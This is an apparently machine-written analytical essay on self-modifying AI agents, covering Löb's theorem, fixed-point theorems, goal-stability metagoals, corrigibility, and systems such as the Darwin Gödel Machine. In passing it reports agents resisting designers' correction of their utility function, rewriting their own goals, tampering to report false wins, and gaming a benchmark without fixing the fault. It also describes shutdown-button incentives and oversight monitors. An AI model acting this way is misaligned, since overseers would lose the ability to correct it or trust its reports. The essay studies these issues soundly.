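Suppose the yes-or-no agent searches for a proof of at most $k$ characters that it will answer no. It answers yes if it finds one, and no otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would answer yes, and the proof system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, the search fails and the agent answers no. Tracing the whole failed search proves that the agent answers no, but every proof of this is longer than $k$ characters. A gate that checks only proofs of up to $k$ characters therefore can't confirm the agent's answer. Without the length limit, the agent would search forever and give no answer.

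Duclaux and colleagues use a program of this kind to show that a certificate of a failed search can require more resources than the search itself. The size of this gap is related to an older question about the length of consistency proofs. Let $\mathrm{Con}(m)$ be the statement that a theory has no proof of a contradiction with at most $m$ symbols. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) presents Friedman and Pudlák's bounds on the shortest proof of $\mathrm{Con}(m)$ within the theory, which has at least $m^\varepsilon$ symbols, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and at most a polynomial in $m$. The lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the theory proved its consistency for all $m$ at once, substituting a particular $m$ would give a proof of $\mathrm{Con}(m)$ with only about $\log m$ symbols, less than $m^\varepsilon$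 for large $m$.

Under these bounds, the agent can overcome part of the Löbian obstacle by using more time and memory. The greenhouse agent can't prove that a successor with the same theory will never derive a contradiction, but it can prove that no contradiction has a derivation of at most $m$ symbols in that theory. Like full consistency, this is enough to trust a conclusion such as "the greenhouse never freezes", provided that $m$ is large enough to cover both the successor's proof and a calculation that would refute the conclusion if it were false.

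A stronger successor may be much harder to verify. According to *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025), a sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency up to a given length with a proof of polynomial size, but the corresponding proof for the next theory, which adds the first theory's consistency as an axiom, is conjectured to be much longer.

It is also unknown whether an agent can prove $\mathrm{Con}(m)$ with only about $m$ symbols, and so trust a successor whose budget is about as large as its own. The outcomes of some games depend on the same question. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether some program finds a proof that another's search fails. Showing that it finds one would give a proof of $\mathrm{Con}(m)$ with about $m$ symbols.

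### Decidable and feasible

Every question about the future behaviour of a machine with finite memory is decidable in principle. If the machine receives no input and has $n$ bits of memory, counting everything that can change, it must halt or repeat a state within $2^n$ steps, and once it repeats a state, it cycles forever. A checker can therefore observe everything the machine will ever do by running it for $2^n$ steps. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) uses the same fact to stop a simulation of a Turing machine with limited tape once the machine has run for more steps than it has configurations. The checker needs about $2n$ bits to hold a copy of the machine's memory and a step counter, so the machine can't check itself in this way.

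Rice's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but that fact alone gives no usable method of checking even a program with one kilobyte of memory. A kilobyte is 8,192 bits and has about $10^{2466}$ states. A computer that had taken $10^{18}$ steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken about $4 \times 10^{35}$ steps, enough to visit every state of a 118-bit memory.

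A proof about a finite machine does not need to check the machine's states one by one, but some true statements about it have no short proof. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) adapts the time hierarchy theorem to proofs and shows that some families of provable statements have proofs within one length bound but not within a sufficiently smaller one. A designer who wants a guarantee about a self-modifying agent therefore has to restrict the agent to modifications with short proofs and produce those proofs.

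## Whether repeated self-modification settles on a stable agent

A self-modifying agent may go on changing forever, even if its designer has proved every permitted modification safe. Let a *modification rule* $F$ map each agent state to the state that replaces it. An agent starting at $x$ then passes through $F(x)$, $F(F(x))$ and so on, and it stops changing if it reaches a fixed point of $F$.

The diagonal theorems establish little about whether repeated self-modification settles on a stable agent. Their proofs construct a fixed point by running a program on its own code, not by modifying an agent repeatedly. For example, the rewrite that adds 1 to a program's output has a fixed point that never halts. But applying it repeatedly to a program that outputs 5 produces programs that output 6, 7, and so on, which never get closer to that fixed point.

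### Two rules for a goal weight

Suppose the greenhouse agent gives weight $w$ to the plants' growth and $1 - w$ to savings on heating, and revises $w$ every night. Under the rule $w \to 0.5w + 0.3$, the only fixed point is 0.6. Starting from 0, five steps give

$$0.3,\quad 0.45,\quad 0.525,\quad 0.5625,\quad 0.58125.$$

Each step halves the distance to 0.6, so the weight converges to 0.6 from any start.

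Under the flip map, $w \to 1 - w$, the weight alternates forever between two values unless it starts at the fixed point, 0.5.

Even a fixed point that the agent approaches may be undesirable. The designers might choose $w = 0.9$ because they care most about the plants, but the first rule moves the weight to 0.75, then 0.675, and eventually arbitrarily close to 0.6.

### Theorems about repeated modification

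Several theorems guarantee fixed points without any self-reference.

| theorem | what it requires | fixed points | does repetition lead to one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banach | a complete metric space; a constant $c < 1$ such that $F$ shrinks every distance to at most $c$ times its size | exactly one | yes, from every start |
| Brouwer, Schauder | a non-empty, compact, convex set; $F$ continuous | at least one | not necessarily |
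| Knaster–Tarski | a complete lattice; $F$ order-preserving | at least one, including a least and a greatest | not necessarily |
| Kleene | a domain; $F$ continuous in Scott's sense | at least one, including a least | yes, from $\bot$ |

A map that satisfies Banach's condition is a *contraction*. Each change is at most $c$ times the previous one, so after $n$ steps the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most $c^n/(1-c)$ times the first change. For the rule $w \to 0.5w + 0.3$, starting from 0, the bound after five steps is 0.01875, which equals the remaining distance.

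Without a single constant $c < 1$ that works for all pairs of points, repeated changes may never settle. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the rule $x \to x + 1/x$ brings any two points closer together, but no such $c$ exists. Under repeated application, the changes shrink towards 0, yet $x$ grows without bound.

A metric space is *complete* if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Without completeness, a contraction can lack a fixed point. For example, if the distance between two whole numbers $m$ and $n$ is $|2^{-m} - 2^{-n}|$, the rule $n \to n + 1$ halves every distance but has no fixed point. Anyone who argues that self-modification has a fixed point because it is a contraction therefore has to specify the metric and show that the space is complete.

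Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces, so it can apply when an agent's state consists of infinitely many probabilities, one for each possible question. Both rules for $w$ continuously map the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that each has a fixed point, but it doesn't determine which of the two converges.

The theorems about order suit agents that only accumulate. For example, if an agent adds every tool that its current tools can build, never removes one, and has only 20 possible tools, it stops changing after at most 20 additions. But a rule that preserves order may not converge from every starting point. Swapping two yes-or-no settings preserves order and leaves "no, no" unchanged, but an agent that starts with "no, yes" alternates between that and "yes, no" forever.

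### Metagoals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes stabilising an AI system's goals with a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals change. Let $G(t)$ be the system's goals at time $t$ and $d$ a metric on goals. The metagoal is for the system to modify itself so that
$$d\big(G(t+N), G(t)\big) < c \cdot d\big(G(t), G(t-N)\big)$$
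for some $c < 1$. The change in goals over each interval of length $N$ should be smaller than the change over the previous interval by at least a fixed factor.

Goertzel then applies Banach's theorem to an operator that maps the probability distribution of the system's whole state over one long interval to its distribution over the next. The argument therefore requires a metric on these distributions as well as on goals. The operator must bring any two distributions closer together, at least on average.

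The metagoal compares successive goals of one system, so it doesn't imply Banach's condition, which compares any two starting points. *Perimetric Contractions and Their Iterates in Complete b-Metric Spaces* (Abbas, Negash and Bogale, 2026) explains the difference. A map is a *graphic contraction* if, for some $q < 1$, each step along any path is at most $q$ times the previous step. If a graphic contraction on a complete metric space has a closed graph, every path converges to a fixed point, but there may be many fixed points. One of the paper's examples is the map that leaves every point unchanged, which is a graphic contraction even though it brings no two points closer together.

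A graphic contraction is a weaker property than a true contraction, but it is better suited to preserving goals because the final goals can depend on the initial ones. If Goertzel's operator were a true contraction, a system that began by valuing plants and one that began by valuing savings would end with the same distribution of goals, so the designers' initial choice would have no lasting effect.

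Even then, the total drift can be large, up to the first change divided by $1 - c$. With $c = 0.9$ and a first change of 0.1, this bound is 1, so the weight $w$ can move from 0 almost to 1 while the agent obeys the metagoal at every step. Preserving the original goals also requires a small first change.

Goertzel describes his treatment as semi-formal and gives no example of a system whose operator contracts. He argues that steady pressure from the metagoal should outweigh other influences, and lists seven ways this may fail. For instance, the system may devote too little effort to the metagoal, random disturbances may be too strong, the metric may miss important differences, or later modifications may work around the metagoal. He also considers systems that revise the metagoal and the metric. For these he introduces a fixed metric on the system, metagoal and metric together, but doesn't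 prove that changes shrink under it. The paper gives reasons to try such metagoals, but they aren't enough to conclude that a real system would converge.

Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem for systems whose goals should keep evolving at a limited pace. The metagoal limits how far the goals may move in each interval. It also requires the system to meet the theorem's hypotheses by keeping its likely future states in a compact, convex set and making them depend continuously on earlier states, which Goertzel concedes may be difficult. Since Schauder's theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, he adds a search for modifications that keep the next distribution close to the present one. He acknowledges that the argument is not a strict proof.

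A distribution can also stay fixed when no agent is stable. Suppose $w$ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The flip map leaves this distribution unchanged, although every agent reverses its priorities at every step. Goertzel's limit on the pace of change would rule out such large jumps, but a slow cycle through many goals can also leave a distribution unchanged. He accepts that a system's goals may change radically even after its distribution has settled.

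Measurements of drift are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The cycles changed only the answers, not the model. On average, the paper's index of drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. The paper reports that 27.5% of tasks converged, but also that 91.5% did. Its count of 173 tasks out of 189 matches the higher percentage, but according to a figure caption, most tasks did not converge. One of its stopping rules requires only that quality change by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row. The iteration $x \to x + 1/x$ passes such a test once $x$ exceeds 100, although $x$ never stops growing.

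### Three ways to value a future self

An agent may also keep its goals because it prefers to. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can replace their policy or utility function at every step, and find that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it values its future.

In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose it now earns an average of 0.5 per move, and each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Continuing to play well is then worth $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$. Suppose also that after the change it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per move by its original utility function.

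| agent | utility function it uses to judge the future | policy it expects to follow | value of keeping its utility function | value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | the one it will have then | either | 5 | 10 |
| ignorant | its current one | its current one | 5 | 5 |
| realistic | its current one | the one it will have then | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent switches to a utility function that rates everything at 1, because it judges outcomes by the ratings its future self will give them. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing this utility function is optimal for such an agent. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep its ratings high.

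The ignorant agent is indifferent to the modification because it expects to go on playing well whatever it does to itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would play carelessly after the modification. Its present move would still earn 0.5, but all its later moves together would be worth only 0.9, so it refuses to modify itself.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so a successor that would act worse after any of them would have a lower expected value than the current policy, and an optimal agent wouldn't choose it. By induction, the same holds at every later step.

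The theorem requires several conditions:

- The agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how each modification would change its behaviour.
- Neither its utility nor its observations depend directly on its modifications.
- Its initial policy is exactly optimal.

The theorem still allows harmless changes. The agent may adopt faster code, or a utility function whose values are all half as large, since neither makes its choices worse. It may also adopt a policy that would perform badly in situations that will never arise. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

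A realistic agent is stable because it chooses to keep its goal. The proof compares the values of the available options and doesn't require the modification rule to be a contraction. It uses compactness only to show that an optimal policy exists. If the rule were a contraction, repeated modification would bring all agents to the same goal, by Banach's theorem. Realistic agents instead keep the goals they start with, so two agents that start at $w = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$ stay at those values.

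A mistaken goal is as stable as a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. It may also modify itself to stop learning new values or to stop exploring.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee no longer holds for agents that are not perfectly rational. One reason is that an agent that mistakenly adopts a slightly different utility function judges the next modification by the new function, so it has no incentive to return to the original.

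### Accepting correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) seeks to remove an agent's incentive to resist its designers. In Hudson's example, a robot has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere blocks such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 to the robot if it refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while a detour to press the button is worth 9 in either case. The robot will take the direct route and refuse any request, but if the designers forbid refusal, it will press the button instead.

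Hudson's transformation lets the robot refuse requests without penalty, but changes the reward. Each action now earns the value it would have had under the original goal if the robot had refused, plus a small bonus if the robot accepts. The direct route earns 10 if the robot refuses and slightly more if it accepts, while the detour earns about 9. The robot therefore takes the direct route and accepts requests.

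The robot has to be *myopic*, maximising only the reward for its present action. Otherwise it would have a reason to protect its goal to collect later rewards. It also receives the reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, which removes the incentive to alter its own goal deliberately.

Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. His proof that it doesn't reduce performance also assumes, roughly, that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. The agent must be able to refuse updates without loss, but must lose something if it blocks them any other way. Such an agent doesn't keep its goal fixed, so whether the goal ever settles depends on the designers' updates.

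### Remaining able to learn

An agent can also modify how it learns. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) conclude that whether such an agent can still learn from a finite number of examples depends on the *capacity* of the family of all prediction rules its modifications could lead it to use. For yes-or-no predictions, capacity is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers.

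For example, an agent might predict yes wherever a polynomial is positive, and raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its fit. With degree 9, it can match all 1,024 ways of labelling ten different points, so a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence that it will predict other inputs correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from finitely many examples remains possible for every source of data if and only if there is a fixed bound on the capacity of the family of all predictors the agent can reach by modifying itself. They assume that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, that the loss per prediction is bounded, and generally that the agent changes one part of its learning system at a time.

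They also propose a gate that accepts a modification only if it improves the score on separate validation examples by at least a margin $\tau$ and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the number of training examples. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the validation examples stay the same, the gate can accept at most $1/\tau$ modifications, or 20 for $\tau = 0.05$. The agent must therefore eventually stop changing, even if its modification rule is not a contraction. Whether it stops at a good state depends on the score. Moser and colleagues showed that accepted updates can raise a bounded score while the true score falls.

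*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the result to safety training. Human feedback is also a finite set of examples, so if an agent's capacity grows without limit, it may accept every correction and still fail to apply the lesson to new cases. This argument depends on the same assumptions as Wang and colleagues' theorem. The theorem also concerns a guarantee for every possible source of data, and an agent without that guarantee may still learn well from a particular source. Large neural networks often do, even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training examples.

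## Checking the assumptions against self-modifying software that exists

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that the Gödel machine had no feasible implementation until language models could write usable code. Since 2024, researchers have built agents that rewrite parts of themselves, so we can compare the theorems' assumptions with working software.

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called its *weights*. To act, it also needs a *scaffold*, the ordinary program around the model that contains its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. Most self-modifying software agents change $\Sigma$ and leave $\theta$ unchanged.

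*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes a Python program that inspects the variables in its running memory and replaces its own functions there. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, a coding agent from 2025 that edits its entire codebase. Live-SWE-Agent, also from 2025, changes its tools while working, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

An agent's abilities can change even when its model is frozen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) hypothesizes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of tasks a frozen model solves, up to some ceiling. If so, an auditor who checks only that the weights are unchanged could miss a large change in the agent. The paper proposes testing this by holding the model fixed and varying the scaffold. An experiment from 2025 had already come close to doing so.

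### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with one coding agent. It has a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The system selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one new feature.
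3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child doesn't need a higher score than its parent to join the archive. Scores only affect which agents become parents. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children is selected as a parent with probability proportional to
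$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}.$$
An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children has weight 0.1. One that solves a fifth and has no children has weight 0.047, so the system selects it about half as often. Once the first agent has nine working children, its weight is 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be selected.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, while the first agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the system now edited files by replacing single passages, attempted a task several times and used a model to select the best attempt.

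These results are from May 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that models had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified problems and that many of the tests it audited reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. These flaws make a score of 50% harder to interpret, but they affect the comparison between the two agents less, since both used the same model and benchmark.

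Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | children that can still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| no archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| the first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
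| always modifies the agent with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

The third version tests whether self-modification itself helps. The difference can be shown in a table like the one for Lawvere's theorem, where the entry in row $a$ and column $x$ is the code that agent $a$ returns when asked to improve agent $x$. The full system uses the diagonal, since each parent modifies itself, while the third version uses only the first agent's row. The full system gave better results, which supports the assumption that agents with higher benchmark scores are also better at modifying code. However, spending wasn't equal, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either of the first two alternatives.

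Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only measured improvements would have rejected both. Keeping such agents poses little risk in this system because the archive also keeps their predecessors and no one used the agents outside the experiment.

The gains carried over to other models unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. With the same substitution on Polyglot, the first agent solved 35.6% of the tasks and the best one solved 36.8%. In a separate experiment on a different fault, one agent got a perfect score without fixing it.

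### Successors that change more of the process

The Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by its effect on all later rewrites, but the Darwin Gödel Machine scores each agent only on its own performance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, estimates an agent's promise from the results of its *clade*, the agent together with its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The actual program only estimates this value from the descendants tested so far.

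The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to propose new features. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure part of the code an agent can edit, so the agent can change how it looks for improvements. In AIDE², another recent system, an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), AIDE² keeps only the changes that hold up on benchmarks set aside for testing them.

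### Statistical tests in place of proofs

None of these benchmark scores comes with a limit on how often the system will accept a change that isn't an improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace proof with a statistical test that provides one. Their gate compares a candidate with the current version on freshly sampled examples. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability of ever installing a candidate that is no better, and the $k$th test may wrongly accept with probability at most
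$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.025 on the first test, 0.0083 on the second and 0.00045 on the tenth. Since $1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k - 1/(k+1)$, the limits for an endless series of tests add up to $\delta$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any wrong acceptance is at most $\delta$. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. The system must therefore fix the candidate before it draws the test examples.

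The guarantee can require many comparisons. With the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 236,000 comparisons are enough to give the first candidate a 90% chance of passing if it is one percentage point better. For the tenth candidate, the figure is about 368,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests most of its working agents on no more than 60 tasks. With 60 comparisons, the same test would accept a first candidate only if its measured advantage exceeded 35 percentage points. More efficient tests exist, but 60 tasks are too few to confirm small improvements with any of them.

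In one simulation where the true scores were known, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of accepting changes over 2,000 runs. When the system adopted whatever looked better on eight comparisons, 76.5% of runs included at least one wrong acceptance. Neither their gate nor a less demanding one that allowed each test a 5% chance of error made any wrong acceptances. In other simulations, their gate made wrong acceptances in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the less demanding gate. But the system ended with lower scores under their gate, because it also rejected more of the useful changes.

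Wu and colleagues also applied the gate to an image classifier that changes its weights. A program trained three copies of the current classifier at different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and proposed the best copy. In 25,000 draws from a pool of images, the first candidate was right 3,941 times when the current version was wrong, and wrong 954 times when the current version was right, so the gate installed it. The next candidate had seemed 0.4 percentage points better during development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to measure its error rate.

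The gate belongs to a protected layer that candidates cannot edit, so it never has to approve another gate, and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The guarantee covers only the average score on the chosen examples and does not rule out a rare but disastrous failure. If the strength of the evidence from any one test also has a fixed limit, the gate almost surely accepts only finitely many changes.

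Tests also give weaker assurance than a proof when the agent must be right on every input. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example with rules that depend on the last three binary digits of a number. One rule answers yes if the last two digits differ, and another answers yes if the third digit from the right is 1. Both answer no to 3 (binary 011) and yes to 5 (101) and 6 (110), but for 1 (001) the first answers yes and the second answers no.

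Suppose we know that the correct rule looks at a fixed subset of a number's last three binary digits and answers yes exactly when an odd number of them are 1. Then testing 3, 5 and 1 identifies the rule for all numbers. Lu proves that no program can find, for every pair of programs, a set of test questions sufficient to tell whether they ever differ, even if both programs always halt. For example, let one program always answer no, and let the other answer yes to $n$ if a machine $M$ halts within $n$ steps. These programs differ exactly when $M$ halts, so comparing their answers on a sufficient set of questions would solve the halting problem.

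### The five questions

To apply the five questions for Lawvere's theorem to the Darwin Gödel Machine, we define a value as the edited code that an agent returns for a given piece of code, or "no result" if it returns nothing.

| question | answer for the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| What are the codes? | The agents' Python code. An agent can receive its own code as a task, so every code is also an input. |
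| Which maps are admitted? | Those that a Python program can compute with the help of the frozen model, including programs that return no result on some inputs. |
| Is the modified diagonal admitted? | Yes, if there is no time limit. A short program can run an agent on its own code and then alter the result. With a fixed limit, that program may run out of time. |
| Does every admitted map have a code? | Yes, among all Python programs. No, among the agents in the archive, of which there are at most 81 after 80 iterations. |
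| What does the fixed point mean? | A result that a further modification leaves unchanged. For "add a comment line", it is "no result", because no text equals itself with a line added. |

Lawvere's theorem therefore applies to the programming language but not to the archive. If we fix the model's random choices, stop each agent after a set time and treat a failed edit as no change, self-modification is a total computable function on programs, so Kleene's recursion theorem also applies. A program that stops immediately on every task is a fixed point of this function, because it never edits anything. The fixed point that Kleene's theorem guarantees may be useless here too.

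### What the agent can write and run

Python can express every computable function, but a model writes only some of the programs that Python allows. In the main experiment, nearly half of all child agents could no longer edit code. Self-modification therefore does not map the set of working agents to itself, and a fixed-point theorem that requires such a map does not apply. The system discards the failed agents. It also can't change the model's weights, the selection of parents or the rule for joining the archive, because these are outside the code it may edit.

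Each run has a strict time limit, so an agent either finishes in time or fails the task. The instructions for proposing features also forbid loops that begin with `while True`, which can leave an agent stuck. A program can easily search for those words, but by Rice's theorem it can't detect every program that runs forever, so the agents are total because of the time limit rather than the ban.

The flip map is a small edit to an agent of this kind, and the flipped agent would join the archive as long as it could still edit code. The map has two fixed points: an agent that answers yes with probability $1/2$ and an agent that never answers. The first could also join the archive, because the model chooses its words partly at random, but the second could not.

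### The interpreter and the agent's own description

The interpreter is everything that turns the scaffold's text into behaviour: the hardware, the operating system, Python and the model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 33.0% with o3-mini, although its text was the same. An agent's text therefore determines its behaviour only if the model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine calls its models through their providers' APIs, so if a provider replaced a model, it would change the behaviour of every agent in the archive without editing any of them.

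A coding agent can read its own scaffold by opening the files, but its weights are usually far too large to read this way. For example, a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes, or 280 billion characters if each byte is written as two characters. That is 70,000 times the 4 million characters that a model can read at once if its limit is a million tokens of about four characters each.

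An agent with access to the file containing its weights can copy that file with one command and compare the two copies byte by byte with another. It can therefore build a successor with exactly the same weights without reading any of them. This resembles a quine, but an agent that reaches its model only through a provider's interface can't do it because it has no access to the file.

### People and outside data in the loop

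Companies also use language models to develop the next models. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production codebase in May 2026. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review had become the constraint. If people must approve the code before it takes effect, the modification depends on their decisions as well as on the model's state.

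On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic states that Claude has not reached the scale's higher level, at which AI works without a person in the loop, in any area it measured. The figures are Anthropic's own and come from a prototype index based on internal work records.

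In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor acts as a gate, checking every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system examines what the agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people receive about 50 of these. The blocking rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed, so it can't establish that the gate is sound.

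No person approves individual changes to the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it is still not a closed system. Zhang and colleagues chose its tasks, time limits and instructions, and its agents can install software packages from outside. The next state of any such system depends on its current state and on what arrives from outside, so there is no single map $F$ to apply repeatedly.

Convergence theorems such as Banach's assume that the same rule applies at every step. Under the rule $w \to 0.5w + 0.3$, the greenhouse agent's goal weight approaches 0.6. Suppose its designers instead alternate between adding 0.3 and adding 0.1. Each rule is a contraction, but the weight ends up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.33. To apply Banach's theorem, we would have to include the designers' schedule in the rule, for example by treating each pair of nights as one step.

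Some results still hold when the agent receives outside input, including the equivalence between self-modification and memory. Lu proves a related bound for agents that can consult an outside source of answers, $A$. If every revision is computable with the help of $A$, then so is every yes-or-no rule the agent can arrive at that always gives an answer. This holds even if the agent rewrites its own improvement procedure. A second source, $E$, can extend the bound to what is computable from $A$ and $E$ together. A fixed data set can't extend it, because a program can contain the whole data set. The bound limits only what is computable at all, so it doesn't rule out very large practical improvements.

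### Which assumptions hold

| assumption | present systems | consequence for the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Every admitted map has a code | Holds for a general programming language; fails for the agents that a run produces | Kleene's and Rice's theorems apply to the language; Lawvere's does not give a fixed point within the archive |
| Closure | Holds without time limits; fails under a fixed limit | No checker with about the same time limit as the agents is right about all of them |
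| Totality | Holds, because the system stops agents that take too long | Moser and colleagues' guarantees for bounded scores are available if the designers can repeat each test exactly |
| Fixed interpreter | Holds approximately, while the model and software stay the same | A fixed program with memory can reproduce the agent's behaviour |
| Access to its own description | Holds for the scaffold; holds for copying the weights only if the agent can reach the file | Self-reference is available, but gives no knowledge of which changes help |
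| The agent accepts changes only with a proof | Fails | Schmidhuber's optimality theorem doesn't apply, and Löb's theorem is no obstacle; Wu and colleagues' bound applies if their gate and sampling conditions hold |
| A space of agents without gaps | Fails, because finite texts are isolated from one another | Continuity doesn't exclude contrary policies, so no such collection contains every continuous policy |
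| One fixed modification rule | Fails when people, new data or changing models affect the next version | Banach's, Brouwer's and the Knaster–Tarski theorem apply only to a model that includes these influences and meets their other hypotheses |

Several of these answers depend on what designers allow the agent to edit. In *Hyperagents*, the agent can already edit its procedure for proposing changes. If a later system could also replace its acceptance test, Wu and colleagues' guarantee would not cover the new test without a separate argument. If the system required a proof that everything the new test accepts is safe, Löb's theorem would become relevant again.
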